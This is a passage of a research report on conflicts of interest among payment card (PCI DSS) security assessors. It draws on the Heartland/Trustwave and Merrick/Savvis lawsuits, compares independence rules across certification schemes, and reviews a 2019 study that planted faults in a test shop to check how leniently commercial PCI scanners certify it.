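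If, for example, 60% of assessors' comments proposed adding outside testing, compared with 20% of banks' comments, that would support the prediction that assessors seek more work. If assessors instead kept asking to replace measurable conditions with words like "appropriate" or "periodic", that would support the prediction of looser rules. If their comments looked much like the banks', that would count against the second premise. The comparison with banks is needed because a request for more testing may simply be good advice.

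Strong evidence for the third premise, that influence changes the text, would be cases in which the council sided with assessors against the banks and the final text followed the assessors' wording. A high adoption rate for assessors' comments would not be enough, since people who know the subject should write better comments. Voting records would be less useful at PCI, because assessors don't vote. But a committee ballot in which a card brand first objected to a change and then accepted it would show who had to be persuaded.

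Outsiders can't do this study because the PCI Security Standards Council shares the comments on a draft only with those who took part, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement before they download the draft. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the council asks companies to make sure their feedback is "appropriate for public viewing", although it doesn't publish that feedback. An assessor that takes part can therefore read everyone else's requests, which cardholders and academics can't see.

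Financial auditing has a more open record, because the US accounting standards board publishes the letters it receives. *The Auditing Oligopoly and Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, by Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, used such letters and found that as mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, reduced the number of big audit firms from eight to four, the remaining firms became more likely to object that proposed standards would make accounts less reliable. The paper's explanation is that bigger firms were more exposed to lawsuits and political attention, and had less need to please clients, who usually want flexibility. This evidence suggests that auditors' preferences about rules depend on how much they fear liability and how hard they have to compete. PCI assessment has hundreds of competing firms, so the same reasoning would predict more pressure for flexibility there,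 but nobody outside the council can check whether this happens.

In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about private international standard-setting. They argue that influence depends largely on getting information early and speaking with one voice, and that national standards bodies helped European firms do both. Simcoe's study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, found that agreement took longer as the commercial stakes grew. Neither study is about security assessors, but a panel of senior assessors provides roughly the same early information and common voice, and cardholders have nothing similar.

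### Schemes that let assessors or sellers closer

Common Criteria laboratories have a more direct role than PCI assessors. They can join vendors and government certifiers in the international technical communities that write protection profiles. These communities also write the evaluation activities, which are the tests a laboratory must carry out. A laboratory can therefore help decide how much work it will later sell. A vendor in the same community may also be its client, and both might prefer tests that are cheap to run and easy to pass.

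Government certifiers are the main check on this. They take part in the communities and decide whether to endorse a finished profile, and a government can refuse to buy products certified against a weak one. Some communities keep drafts and discussions in public repositories, which makes them a better place than PCI to test whether laboratories push for lighter or heavier testing.

FedRAMP keeps assessors further from the security controls, since NIST writes the catalogue for all federal systems and assessors can only comment on it, as anyone can. They have more at stake in FedRAMP's own rules on how often assessments happen and what they must include. Assessors advised on the 2026 version of those rules, but the government made the final decision.

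Some organizations both publish standards and sell certification, so the scheme owner itself has a conflict of interest when the rules are written. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which grew out of a British standard. Its Japanese subsidiary is also on the PCI roundtable. BSI runs standards and certification as separate businesses within one group, and committees of outside experts write the standards. Other certifiers can also sell ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, so BSI would get only part of the benefit if it influenced the text to increase demand.

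UL, the American product safety organization, has gone further in separating the two activities. A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes the standards, and a company, UL Solutions, sells testing and certification. But when UL Solutions went public in 2024, the non-profit sold the shares and kept voting control, so it still benefits when testing is profitable.

HITRUST owns a security framework widely used in American health care, reviews the assessments and issues the certificates, while outside firms paid by the client do the testing. This gives HITRUST some distance from the client during the assessment, but it still has an interest in what the framework says, because every certificate brings it revenue and no competitor can issue one. It could gain from a standard that many customers demand and most applicants can pass, though it would lose if buyers stopped trusting the certificates.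 Similar questions already arise in AI assurance about who wrote two recent standards, AIUC-1 and AEF-1.

### Why a committee would want assessors

On a standards committee, a card brand may know which weaknesses lead to fraud, a merchant knows what a control costs, and an assessor that has visited hundreds of companies knows which requirements it can check. If a draft tells companies to review their security logs "regularly", the assessor can point out that one client does it every day and another once a year, and that both will expect to pass. That advice would make the rule stricter and lenient findings easier to detect.

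Keeping assessors out could therefore produce the vague standard that critics fear. The defence is especially strong for PCI, where assessors can advise but the card brands make the decisions. The brands lose money and reputation through fraud, so they have reason to ignore advice that only helps assessors. But they also want shops to keep accepting cards, so their interests aren't identical to cardholders'. The council's rules also require its Management Committee to give "special consideration to the business implications in the market".

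Many standards committees rely on procedure instead of excluding anyone. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, requires them to seek a balance of interests, respond to objections, offer an appeal and let affected parties take part. For safety standards, it normally allows no single interest category more than a third of the seats. This balance depends on members disclosing their interests. PCI's Board of Advisors similarly has separate seats for merchants, financial institutions, vendors and service providers, but the working groups that write the drafts do not.

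Recusal, where a member with a conflict steps out of a decision, is less useful on these committees. Almost every requirement affects an assessor's work, so a strict recusal rule would effectively exclude assessors altogether. Recusal makes more sense for narrow questions, such as how often outside assessments are required or how many years of experience a new assessor needs. An assessor could explain what a quarterly test involves, then leave the vote to people who won't be paid to do the testing.

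Procedures can also fail without anyone breaking them. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered a proposal, already approved by a specialist panel, to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model code for buildings. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it lost 394 to 390. The plastic industry appealed within the association and lost because the steel companies had got around the rules without violating them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to such conduct. The case satisfies the third premise unusually well because the recruits clearly changed the result.

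### Has an assessor bent a security standard?

No well-known case shows an assessor distorting a security standard for its own benefit. The closest comparison comes from boiler safety. In the early 1970s, a dominant manufacturer of boiler safety devices wanted to stop a rival, Hydrolevel, whose device had a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes the boiler code, and the chairman of one of its subcommittees was an executive at the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The manufacturer worked with him on a question to the society about such delays. He then wrote the society's answer, which cast doubt on the safety of devices like Hydrolevel's, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to discourage customers.

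In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable after an official from an inspection company helped misuse a safety standard to the detriment of a manufacturer's competitor. The interpretation of the code changed, but its text did not. The obvious beneficiary was the manufacturer, not a firm seeking more inspections. Security schemes frequently issue interpretations in FAQs and technical rulings, which attract much less attention than a new version of the standard.

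A famous example of a suspect security standard involves an intelligence agency rather than an assessor or certification seller. In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict the output. Leaked documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013, and NIST later withdrew the method. The researchers found the problem in the published text, without seeing any committee papers. Reading the text can expose a mathematical back door, but it works poorly for a phrase like "appropriate protection", which an honest committee might have chosen as well.

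The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that assessors behave well. The steel case had an open vote to count, and in the boiler case a lawsuit revealed what had happened behind the society's letter. Outsiders can't see PCI's comment files, and they have even less to compare with the final text when assessors advise the roundtable. The council began work on the next version of PCI DSS with a comment round in June and July 2026, in which each company could submit up to 50 entries. If it published those entries with the companies' names, researchers could compare what assessors, banks and merchants asked for before the new text is final.

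## Assessors who also sell advice and repairs

PCI assessors have little formal power over the text of PCI DSS, but they can earn money from it twice at the same client, first by helping the client meet the standard and then by certifying that it does. The PCI Security Standards Council limits this in an FAQ entry, *Is a QSA Employee that designs, develops, or implements specific controls*. An employee who recommends, designs, develops, provides or implements a control for a client may not assess that control or any requirement it affects. A colleague at the same firm may assess them if he or she had no part in the work, but the firm must keep the two jobs separate in a way it can document and defend.

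The ban applies only to the individual assessor and the specific control involved. An engineer who set up a shop's firewall can't assess it, but the FAQ entry doesn't stop the same engineer from assessing the shop's password rules. But taken literally, the word "recommends" would also bar assessors from checking a repair they had told the client how to make, even though such checks are a normal part of an assessment.

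### When the consulting is worth more than the audit

Suppose an assessment firm sells an online shop a $600,000 project to separate its card systems from the rest of its network, and also charges $150,000 for the yearly audit. One of the firm's engineers designs the separation. A colleague does the audit and finds a forgotten server that connects the two parts.

The PCI rule helps because the colleague can report the server without admitting a personal mistake, and is more likely to notice it than the engineer who first overlooked it. But a strict finding could still lose the firm both contracts. In the earlier model, leniency is profitable when the chance of discovery is below q(R + A)/L. Audit income (R) is now $150,000 and advisory income (A) is $600,000, while the chance of losing the client (q) stays at 0.3 and the loss from being caught (L) stays at $2 million. With the audit alone,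 a strict finding costs the firm $45,000 on average, so leniency is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 2.25%. Adding the consulting contract raises the average cost to $225,000 and the threshold to 11.25%.

The earlier model also left out the cost of fixing the firm's own mistakes. If the firm has to redo its faulty design for free, it loses $100,000 whether or not the client leaves. The total is then $325,000 and the threshold is 16.25%. Giving the audit to a colleague changes none of these amounts.

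When one employee advises a client and a colleague assesses it, the colleague's pay and reporting line might affect how much they want to protect the consulting project. An assessor whose bonus depends only on the quality of audits has less reason to protect it than one who reports to the partner who sold it. The council's FAQ entry calls for "adequate" separation of duties but doesn't mention pay or reporting lines, so a firm could comply on paper with both employees working for the same boss.

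### Same knowledge, same firm

American Banker's *Conflict-of-Interest Debate Brewing Over PCI Standard* covered this dispute in 2007, when the council was still new and had no formal policy against assessors selling both audits and repairs. Mark Lippman, a senior partner at the assessor Arsenal Security Group, defended the practice, arguing that the two services require similar knowledge. He also thought that reputation would keep assessors honest, because an assessor that let faults through could be liable after a breach and might lose its PCI status. Evan Tegethoff of Accuvant, another assessor, said that pushing a product specifically for PCI compliance could breach a firm's contract with the council, and that assessors had to disclose any help with repairs in their audit reports.

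Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, objected that assessors would be certifying their own work and warned that they could widen the scope of an assessment to sell more services. If Litan was right on both points, a merchant could pay for protection it doesn't need and still get a certificate that its bank shouldn't trust.

The council's general manager, Bob Russo, replied that no assessed company had complained. That isn't very reassuring, because a merchant might complain about unnecessary repairs but has no reason to complain about an easy pass, and the bank that would object to an easy pass doesn't see it happen. Russo's point about cost was stronger, since using one supplier is simpler than using three or four and probably cheaper. Merchants were also free to do the repairs themselves, and Russo said that many of the largest did.

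The argument about knowledge is sound, but it supports less than Lippman wanted. It explains why people who repair systems make good assessors, but not why they should assess the same client they advise. The knowledge would be just as useful if each firm assessed its competitors' customers, and Arsenal itself had never done both jobs for one client.

Reputation deters bad assessments only if somebody discovers them. A later test that used planted faults to check scanning vendors suggests that the risk of discovery was low. Research on whether consulting income biases company auditors has had mixed results. Chris Noell, who ran a PCI consulting company that was not an assessor, told American Banker that the person who does the audit should not be the person who applies the fix. The council eventually adopted a similar rule.

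### Heartland and Trustwave

Trustwave was the assessor for Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, when criminals broke into Heartland. The two companies' dealings are unusually well documented because Heartland's insurers later tried to recover $30 million from Trustwave, and the Delaware Superior Court reviewed the contracts and evidence in a March 2024 ruling.

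In October 2004 Heartland hired Ambiron, a firm that merged with Trustwave the following year, to validate its compliance and scan its systems every month. In February 2005 Heartland signed a "Preferred Sales Agent Agreement" with Trustwave, under which Heartland could earn commission for referring clients. In a December 2007 contract, Trustwave agreed to provide monthly scans and the annual Report on Compliance, along with instructions for fixing whatever the scans found and recommendations for dealing with failed requirements.

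Trustwave was therefore judging a company that could also bring it customers. A payment processor deals with many merchants that need PCI certificates, so its referrals could easily be worth more than the fees it paid itself, which the insurers estimated at $80,000. If Trustwave had failed Heartland, it might have lost those referrals. Heartland also had a reason to recommend Trustwave that was unrelated to the quality of its assessments. The court did not say whether Heartland sent Trustwave any business, or how much.

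Heartland kept its ordinary network, used for email and office work, separate from its secure network for card data. In July 2007 a payroll application on the ordinary network became vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Trustwave's scans in August and September did not cover the application, because the ordinary network was supposed to have no connection to the card data. In late December a hacker used the flaw to plant malware. Heartland noticed the malware within two days and tried to remove it, but traces stayed on the network for over a year.

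Trustwave started work on the compliance report in January 2008. It interviewed 18 employees, reviewed 17 documents and issued the final version in April. The earliest known intrusion into the card network came on May 14. Investigators found at least three connections between the two networks that the hackers could have used, including a virtual private network (VPN) link that Heartland's chief technology officer had set up. In October, Visa contacted Heartland about suspected fraud. By the time the breach was closed, the thieves had taken more than 88 million card numbers.

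Heartland argued that Trustwave's report proved it had complied with PCI DSS. Visa disagreed, concluding from a more thorough forensic investigation that violations of the standard had led to the theft. Visa used its formula to calculate that Heartland owed $138 million, and the two settled for $60 million. Two insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid Heartland their policy limits of $20 million and $10 million, and in 2018 they demanded the money from Trustwave.

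Trustwave asked the Delaware court to declare that it owed nothing. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that the insurers then sued in Illinois for professional malpractice.

### Who was to blame?

The insurers said Trustwave should have spotted the connections between the networks and widened both the scans and the assessment. Their best evidence was an appendix in Trustwave's own report. It described "compensating controls", the alternative protections a client may use when it can't meet a requirement as written, and three of them mentioned VPN access to the card network. The insurers cited experts on both sides who said this link brought the infected network within the scope of the assessment. The insurers also complained that Trustwave had assigned an inexperienced assessor.

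Trustwave had a strong answer about the scans. Under the PCI scanning procedures, the client was ultimately responsible for deciding what to scan and for any break-in through something it left out. The insurers' expert had no direct evidence that the payroll application was connected to the card network at the time of the scans. A scan might have missed the flaw anyway, since automated tools don't catch every fault of this kind.

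Trustwave defended the compliance report by saying that Heartland had not told it everything. According to an internal Trustwave email, Heartland described the December incident as a vulnerability, without saying that a hacker had already exploited it. The contract required Heartland to report any "suspected breach". The insurers argued that planting malware was not a breach until data left the network, though an assessor would surely have wanted to know about the malware.

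Panettieri (2018), in *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit*, quotes Trustwave's reply that an assessment never guarantees security and that Heartland had made no claim against it. The insurers' own expert partly agreed with the first point, testifying that "security is not a thing you can validate". The lack of a claim from Heartland is weaker evidence for Trustwave, because Heartland's 2007 contract appeared to limit any claim to the fees it had paid.

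The judge declined to rule for either side on the main dispute, whether Trustwave had done its work with the care it promised, and left it for trial. But the judge was unimpressed by Trustwave's argument that Heartland's poor clean-up excused Trustwave's own mistakes. Heartland needed approval from Trustwave or another assessor to stay in business, so it was unlikely to ignore advice on how to comply. Because a client can replace its assessor but can't do without one, an assessor willing to risk the account has real power over the client.

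The evidence supports several explanations for the bad certificate. Heartland withheld some information. Trustwave may have lacked the skill to see what the VPN link meant. The scanning rules let a client leave its weakest system out of an outside check, although nothing suggests that clients or assessors had shaped the rules to allow this. Trustwave may also have been lax, since it described the link in its own report. The insurers accused Trustwave of careless work, but it could have been careless without wanting to protect its fees or referrals.

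The current PCI separation rule would have made no difference. Heartland's own chief technology officer set up the VPN link, so Trustwave wasn't checking its own work, and the rule doesn't cover commissions. To find out whether the referral contract affected Trustwave's findings, a researcher would have to compare its findings at companies that sent it customers with those at similar companies that didn't.

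### Suing the assessor

Assessors who let a problem pass face less risk of liability than Lippman assumed in 2007, partly because they write limits into their contracts. Trustwave's 2007 contract with Heartland made it liable only for gross negligence, only up to the fees Heartland had paid, and not for indirect losses. Another clause required Trustwave to cover certain claims arising from broken promises, and the judge could not tell which clause took priority. But the judge held that the $80,000 limit was enforceable if it applied, even though it was less than 0.3% of what the insurers had paid.

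The judge reasoned that without the limit, security providers would have to raise their prices dramatically or go bankrupt after a single mistake, while a limit equal to the fees still puts their profits at stake. That reasoning is fair for honest mistakes, but the limit does little to deter leniency. If an assessor expects to earn another $80,000 from a client and a strict finding has a 30% chance of losing that client, leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 30%, assuming the only penalty is repaying $80,000. Beyond that repayment, the assessor risks only its reputation and its PCI status, unless a court finds fraud and refuses to apply the limit.

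Disclaimers also helped Trustwave in a case about Euronet, another payment processor. Trustwave had scanned Euronet's systems, tried to break into them and assessed their compliance. In December 2011 Euronet discovered that a software vendor had not switched on some encryption, and that malware had exposed about two million card numbers. Euronet's insurer covered about $6 million in damages and sued Trustwave. JD Supra (2016) reports that a Delaware judge dismissed the insurer's claims that Trustwave had implicitly guaranteed accurate work, because the contracts validly excluded such guarantees. Other claims survived long enough for the insurer to seek evidence about which Trustwave company had done what.

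A bank that relies on a certificate usually has no contract with the assessor. Merrick Bank faced this problem in *Merrick Bank v. Savvis*. Merrick handled card payments for about 125,000 merchants and wanted to use the processor CardSystems, but only once CardSystems was certified under Visa's security programme, the forerunner of PCI DSS. In June 2004 the assessor Savvis recommended that Visa list CardSystems as fully compliant. The next year CardSystems disclosed a breach that may have exposed 40 million card numbers. According to Merrick's complaint, CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years when Savvis approved it. Hunton, a law firm, puts Merrick's claim at $16 million.

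InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) identifies Merrick's lack of a contract with Savvis as the bank's main legal obstacle, because it had to rely on negligence and negligent misrepresentation instead. Under the misrepresentation rule in the US District Court for the District of Arizona's *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), a professional who carelessly gives false information is liable only to a limited group of people whom it meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide. It isn't liable to others merely because they could be expected to see the information and act on it.

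Savvis argued that nothing it had told Merrick distinguished the bank from other banks in the Visa and Mastercard systems. The same court had accepted that argument when it dismissed a similar claim by an insurer of card-issuing banks, according to InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis Update* (2009). Savvis also warned that a broader rule would expose it to unlimited claims.

Merrick had a better case than most banks because it had made the certificate a condition of doing business with one processor. In January 2010 the court denied Savvis's motion to end the suit. But under the rule, the more people rely on a certificate, the harder it is for any one of them to show that the assessor had them in mind.

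The court also recorded a dispute over how much time the assessors had spent at CardSystems. Merrick first said that a firm called Cable & Wireless had spent three days there, in Arizona, in 2003. Merrick later said discovery had shown that the firm spent only one day there, and that nobody had visited for Savvis's work in 2004. Savvis pointed out that Merrick's own forensic investigator had needed only three days on site. Even so, one day would be very little for a company that processed millions of card numbers.

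Lawsuits can end before a court considers the assessor's work. After the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, two banks named Trustwave in a class action filed on March 24, 2014. About a week later, eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* (2014) reported that they had dropped it. Insurers have more money and patience than most plaintiffs, and a Delaware Supreme Court ruling will probably give them more leverage in settlement talks, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle for Cyber Incident Recovery*. But that case involved a software provider, and the ruling may not help much against an assessor with a strong liability limit.

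### Remediation and revocation

If courts seldom punish assessors, the council has to. According to Hunton, the council announced in late 2008 that it would strengthen its oversight to "make sure no one is rubber-stamping something". Its milder sanction is remediation, a period in which an assessor has to correct its practices but stays on the council's list, marked as in remediation.

The PCI Security Standards Council says an assessor can enter remediation for reasons such as missing documentation in a series of reports, a weak internal quality programme or a lapsed insurance policy. None of these concerns independence from the client, although poor documentation can hide a lenient finding. The council also declares "full confidence" in every assessor on its list, including those in remediation. A bank that sees its merchant's assessor listed as in remediation can't tell whether the assessor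 passed a dangerous system or forgot to renew its insurance. Publishing the reasons would be more useful than publishing the number of firms in remediation, since that number could rise because assessors got worse or because supervision got stricter.

The council took the more serious step of revocation in August 2011, when it removed the assessor CSO. Clients CSO had already certified kept their validated status, while those still going through the process had to look for another assessor (Dark Reading, 2011). The council advised all of CSO's clients to have a new assessor review their security. Letting certified clients keep their status spared companies that had done nothing wrong, but it left certificates in force from a firm the council no longer trusted. A business relying on one of those certificates couldn't tell whether the client was secure or had merely passed a weak assessment.

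Richard Mackey, the consultant who wrote the Dark Reading article, thought the case would frighten careless assessors, partly because most of them had other lines of business that a scandal could damage. This is a reasonable point in favour of firms that sell several services. A firm with a large consulting business has more to lose from a public sanction, so L rises along with A. Whether L rises enough depends on how often the council catches careless assessors.

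### Stricter rules elsewhere

The US Department of Defense has a stricter rule than PCI for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Anyone who has helped a contractor prepare for a CMMC assessment may not take part in certifying that contractor for three years. The ban covers assessment firms as well as individuals, so a firm can't avoid it by sending a different employee. Under this rule, the assessor in the online shop example would have to choose between the $600,000 project and the $150,000 audit.

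CMMC also requires its assessment firms to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The 2012 edition classifies these bodies by their independence. A type A body may not design, supply, install or maintain the items it inspects, but a type C body may if it has internal safeguards and the same person doesn't do both jobs on the same item. PCI's rule closely resembles the one for type C, the least strict category for bodies that inspect for outside customers.

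| Scheme | Who may not assess | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| PCI | The employee who recommended or worked on the control | No end date given |
| FedRAMP | The firm that advised on the service | Two years |
| CMMC | The firm or person that helped the contractor prepare | Three years |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | A body that designs, supplies, installs or maintains the items | As long as it does that work |
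| ISO/IEC 17020, type C | The person who worked on the item | No end date given |

When a ban covers the whole firm, a contractor that hires an assessor for advice has one fewer to choose from when it needs a certificate, which is a problem where assessors are scarce. The ban also leaves assessors some incentive to be lenient. An assessor might pass a contractor this year in the hope of selling it consulting next year, losing only the chance to assess it again soon afterwards. Two small firms could agree to assess each other's consulting clients, which would give each a reason to go easy on the other's work.

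None of these bans covers referrals. Companies that sell compliance software, which collects the evidence a client needs for a security audit, often recommend auditors who already know the product. This can save time and money. But an auditor that gets most of its clients this way depends on the software company, whose customers want to pass quickly, even if the auditor sells no consulting. If assessors had to disclose referral arrangements in their reports, relying parties would at least know about them. Under such a rule, if Heartland's 2005 sales agreement was still in force in 2008, its acquiring banks could have read about the commissions in the report in which the assessor found it compliant.

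## A test of payment card scanners with planted faults

In the Heartland case, nobody could say for certain what Trustwave's scans should have found. Rahaman and colleagues avoided that problem in 2019 by planting faults in their own online shop and ordering commercial scans of it.

### How the test worked

The shop ran on OpenCart, free software that real merchants use. A visitor could open an account, fill a cart and check out through a dummy payment service. The researchers planted 35 weaknesses. Six involved stored data, such as card numbers kept in plain text, and nobody can check for these from outside. The other 29 were detectable over the internet, and a merchant would have to fix 26 of those before a scanner could properly pass the site.

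A weakness had to be fixed if it scored 4.0 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. A weakness with a lower score had to be fixed only if the PCI rules named it as a failure whatever its score, as they did for a database that anyone on the internet can reach.

The researchers tested six scanners. Four came from vendors on the PCI council's approved list and two from firms that sold PCI scans without approval. Prices ranged from $236 to $2,995 a year. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's engine, so the six scanners produced only five separate sets of results.

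Each scanner first checked the shop with every weakness active. The researchers then repaired only what the scanner required for a pass and ordered another scan. All six scanners eventually certified the shop, and the weaknesses that remained show how insecure a shop could be and still pass.

### One scanner's path to a certificate

Scanner 4 cost $495 a year. Its first scan sent about 147,000 requests over more than three hours and detected 17 of the 29 weaknesses. For the shop to pass, the researchers had to set a database password, install a valid encryption certificate, update the software for remote logins and make several smaller repairs. The new certificate also fixed a weakness that the scanner had missed. The shop passed after these changes, which removed ten weaknesses in total.

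The test site still had 18 of its planted faults. The scanner had reported that the database was open to the internet but didn't require the researchers to close it. It had also reported an encryption certificate issued for the wrong domain name, which can help an attacker intercept traffic, but didn't require them to fix it. It did not detect that both login forms were vulnerable to SQL injection, the type of attack hackers first used to enter Heartland's ordinary network.

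Scanner 2 was much stricter. It detected 21 weaknesses, and the shop had only seven left when it passed. But it also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist, because an experimental test gave the wrong result on the shop's currency menu. The researchers had to change working code to get the certificate. A merchant could fairly have left Scanner 2 over that, so a strict scanner can lose clients for good reasons as well as bad ones.

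### Missed faults and waived faults

A scanner could miss a mandatory fault in the shop or report it without requiring a repair. The second is better evidence of leniency, because the software had found the fault and passed the shop anyway, whereas a miss mainly reflects the scanner's capability.

The table uses the fault-by-fault results to separate the two. The columns for missed and waived faults cover 25 of the 26 mandatory faults, leaving out a firewall item that the study counts inconsistently in its totals. The last column is the study's own total and includes faults that merchants didn't have to fix.

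| Scanner | Price per year | Approved | Detected, of 29 | Mandatory faults missed | Mandatory faults waived | Left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 12 | 5 | 18 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 11 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 20 | 2 | 25 |

The scanners with five waivers missed more than twice as many mandatory faults as they waived, and every other scanner missed far more than it waived. Many of the missed faults were in the shop's own code, where they are hard to find from outside. The scanners' traffic suggests that they looked for these faults. The researchers also tried four general website scanners on the faults the PCI scanners missed. The two commercial ones found none of them, and only one of the two free ones found an SQL injection flaw.

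One missed fault was easy to find, though. All six scanners certified a shop that let customers send their login details over an unencrypted connection. To detect this, a scanner only has to open an unencrypted connection and check whether the server redirects it to an encrypted one. The free scanner w3af reported the fault. Scanner 5 reported the same problem on the database tool's login page but not on the shop's own forms. That inconsistency looks more like poor design than a favour to clients.

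The waivers are harder to excuse. Five of the six scanners waived at least one mandatory fault. All six detected the open database, but only Scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop for it.

The open database may have passed for an innocent reason. It has no CVSS score, so software that fails only faults scored 4.0 or above will pass it unless the vendor has programmed the exception. But that doesn't explain the certificate with the wrong domain name, which the researchers scored at 5.3 and three of the scanners reported without requiring a repair.

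Vendors also have some discretion over the scores. Qualys, a scanning vendor, imports scores from a NIST database but assigns its own to flaws that have no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to its *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*. A mistake in how one shop set up its server usually has no entry. A vendor can turn a fail into a pass by scoring such a mistake at 3.9 instead of 5.3, so even a numerical rule can be as flexible as the word "appropriate". The study kept its scanners anonymous, and nothing links Qualys to the waivers.

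The waivers are consistent with vendors going easy on the clients who pay them, but don't prove it. All four approved scanners made the researchers switch off TLS 1.0, an outdated encryption protocol, although the study didn't count that repair as mandatory. A vendor trying only to please clients would not have required it. Low prices don't explain the leniency either, since Scanner 1 cost twelve times as much as Scanner 5 and waived more.

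Because the scans ran without human involvement, a waiver was probably a product setting rather than a favour to one shop. That changes the calculation in the earlier model. If a vendor has 10,000 clients paying $250 each, and failing shops for open databases would drive away 4% of them, the stricter setting would cost the vendor $100,000 a year, even though no single client matters much. But a lenient setting is cheap to discover, because a single test purchase can reveal how the vendor treats every client. The researchers spent $1,198 on the whole set of scans, with free trials for two of them. Checking a human auditor's leniency would cost far more and reveal less about the auditor's other clients.

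The results also help distinguish lax assessment from a captured standard. Scanning vendors may have helped write the rules, since the first edition of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010) says an "ASV Taskforce" constructed it before the council finalized it. But by 2019 the written rules clearly prohibited several of the waivers, so in those cases the vendors failed to apply rules that were strict enough.

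### What 1,203 real shops looked like

The researchers then checked whether real shops had similar faults. They couldn't attack live websites, so they wrote a tool that ran 17 of the 29 checks without disrupting the sites. They scanned 1,203 sites that took card payments, and 1,031 (86%) had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. Only 68 had no faults.

The 86% depends heavily on one check. On 760 sites, the home page loaded external scripts without verifying that they were unaltered. The researchers counted this as a violation of the general rules on secure coding, but among the PCI scanners only Scanner 2 had detected it in the test shop. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0* lists rules on payment-page scripts among the changes in version 4.0, which suggests that the duty to verify scripts was less explicit before. The tool also checked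 only home pages, where customers may never enter a card number.

Even so, most of the finding holds under a stricter reading. The researchers found two or more mandatory faults on 520 sites, so at least 43% would have failed without the script check. Some of the other faults were serious: 169 sites didn't redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 112 ran vulnerable software for remote logins, and 59 had a database port open to the internet, though none of those databases accepted the default password. The researchers found an open database port on 27 of the 105 shops from the bottom of a popularity ranking and on none of the 288 from the top.

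The survey is weaker evidence about certification than the planted-fault test, because the researchers didn't know which shops held certificates. They assumed that most had passed an external scan, since banks require proof of compliance. But the PCI Security Standards Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors* explains that version 4 of the standard was the first to require these scans for SAQ A, a self-assessment questionnaire used by shops that leave card processing to an outside provider. Some of the 1,203 shops may therefore never have had to pass one. Others may have changed their systems since their last scan. The researchers also suggest that banks may not have examined the merchants' reports properly. Because of these other possible explanations, the survey is only weak evidence that lenient scanners were the cause, though it is good evidence that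 many shops had dangerous faults.

### What the test leaves open

The researchers tested four approved scanners, a small sample of the 97 vendors on the council's list in April 2019. They chose the four for apparent quality and affordability, not at random. If the selection worked as intended, typical vendors might have been worse, but the test can't confirm that. The test is also too small to show whether approved scanners are better than unapproved ones.

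The scanners are anonymous because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. The anonymity weakens the argument that reputation keeps assessors honest, at least for scanning. A bank that reads the study can't tell whether its merchants use Scanner 1 or Scanner 2, and Scanner 2's vendor can't use the results to win customers who want a thorough check.

The study examined the self-assessment questionnaires but not on-site audits by QSAs. The most comprehensive questionnaire had 340 questions, and the researchers judged that a scanner could verify only 31 of the answers. Even with a perfect scanner, the bank would have to rely mostly on the merchant's own answers.

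The test's biggest gap on the question of incentives is that it has no comparison group, because merchants pay for all of these scanners. If a bank or the council had paid the same vendors to scan the same shop, a drop in waivers would have been strong evidence that being paid by the merchant influenced the results. The council may already have something close to this comparison. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors*, the council tests each vendor's product before listing it, and vendors need re-approval every year. If a vendor's product failed a shop for an open database in the council's test but passed a paying merchant with the same fault, a lack of skill could not explain the difference.

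### The council's response and the rules since

The researchers sent their paper to the council in May 2019. The council passed the paper to the companies that run its test systems. It also said it routinely warned scanning vendors or removed them from the list after feedback from their customers. Such feedback, like the complaints Russo relied on in 2007, is unlikely to reveal easy passes.

The council also said that it made preventing vendors from gaming its approval test a priority, and kept changing the test for this reason. Its test systems left out faults scoring below 4.0, which is sensible if merchants don't have to fix them. If they also left out faults with no score, a vendor could get approved without showing that its scanner fails a shop that has an open database. The council added that banks and card brands needed efficient, automatic ways to inspect compliance reports. Rahaman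 and colleagues agreed, since nobody can carefully read millions of reports and questionnaires every quarter.

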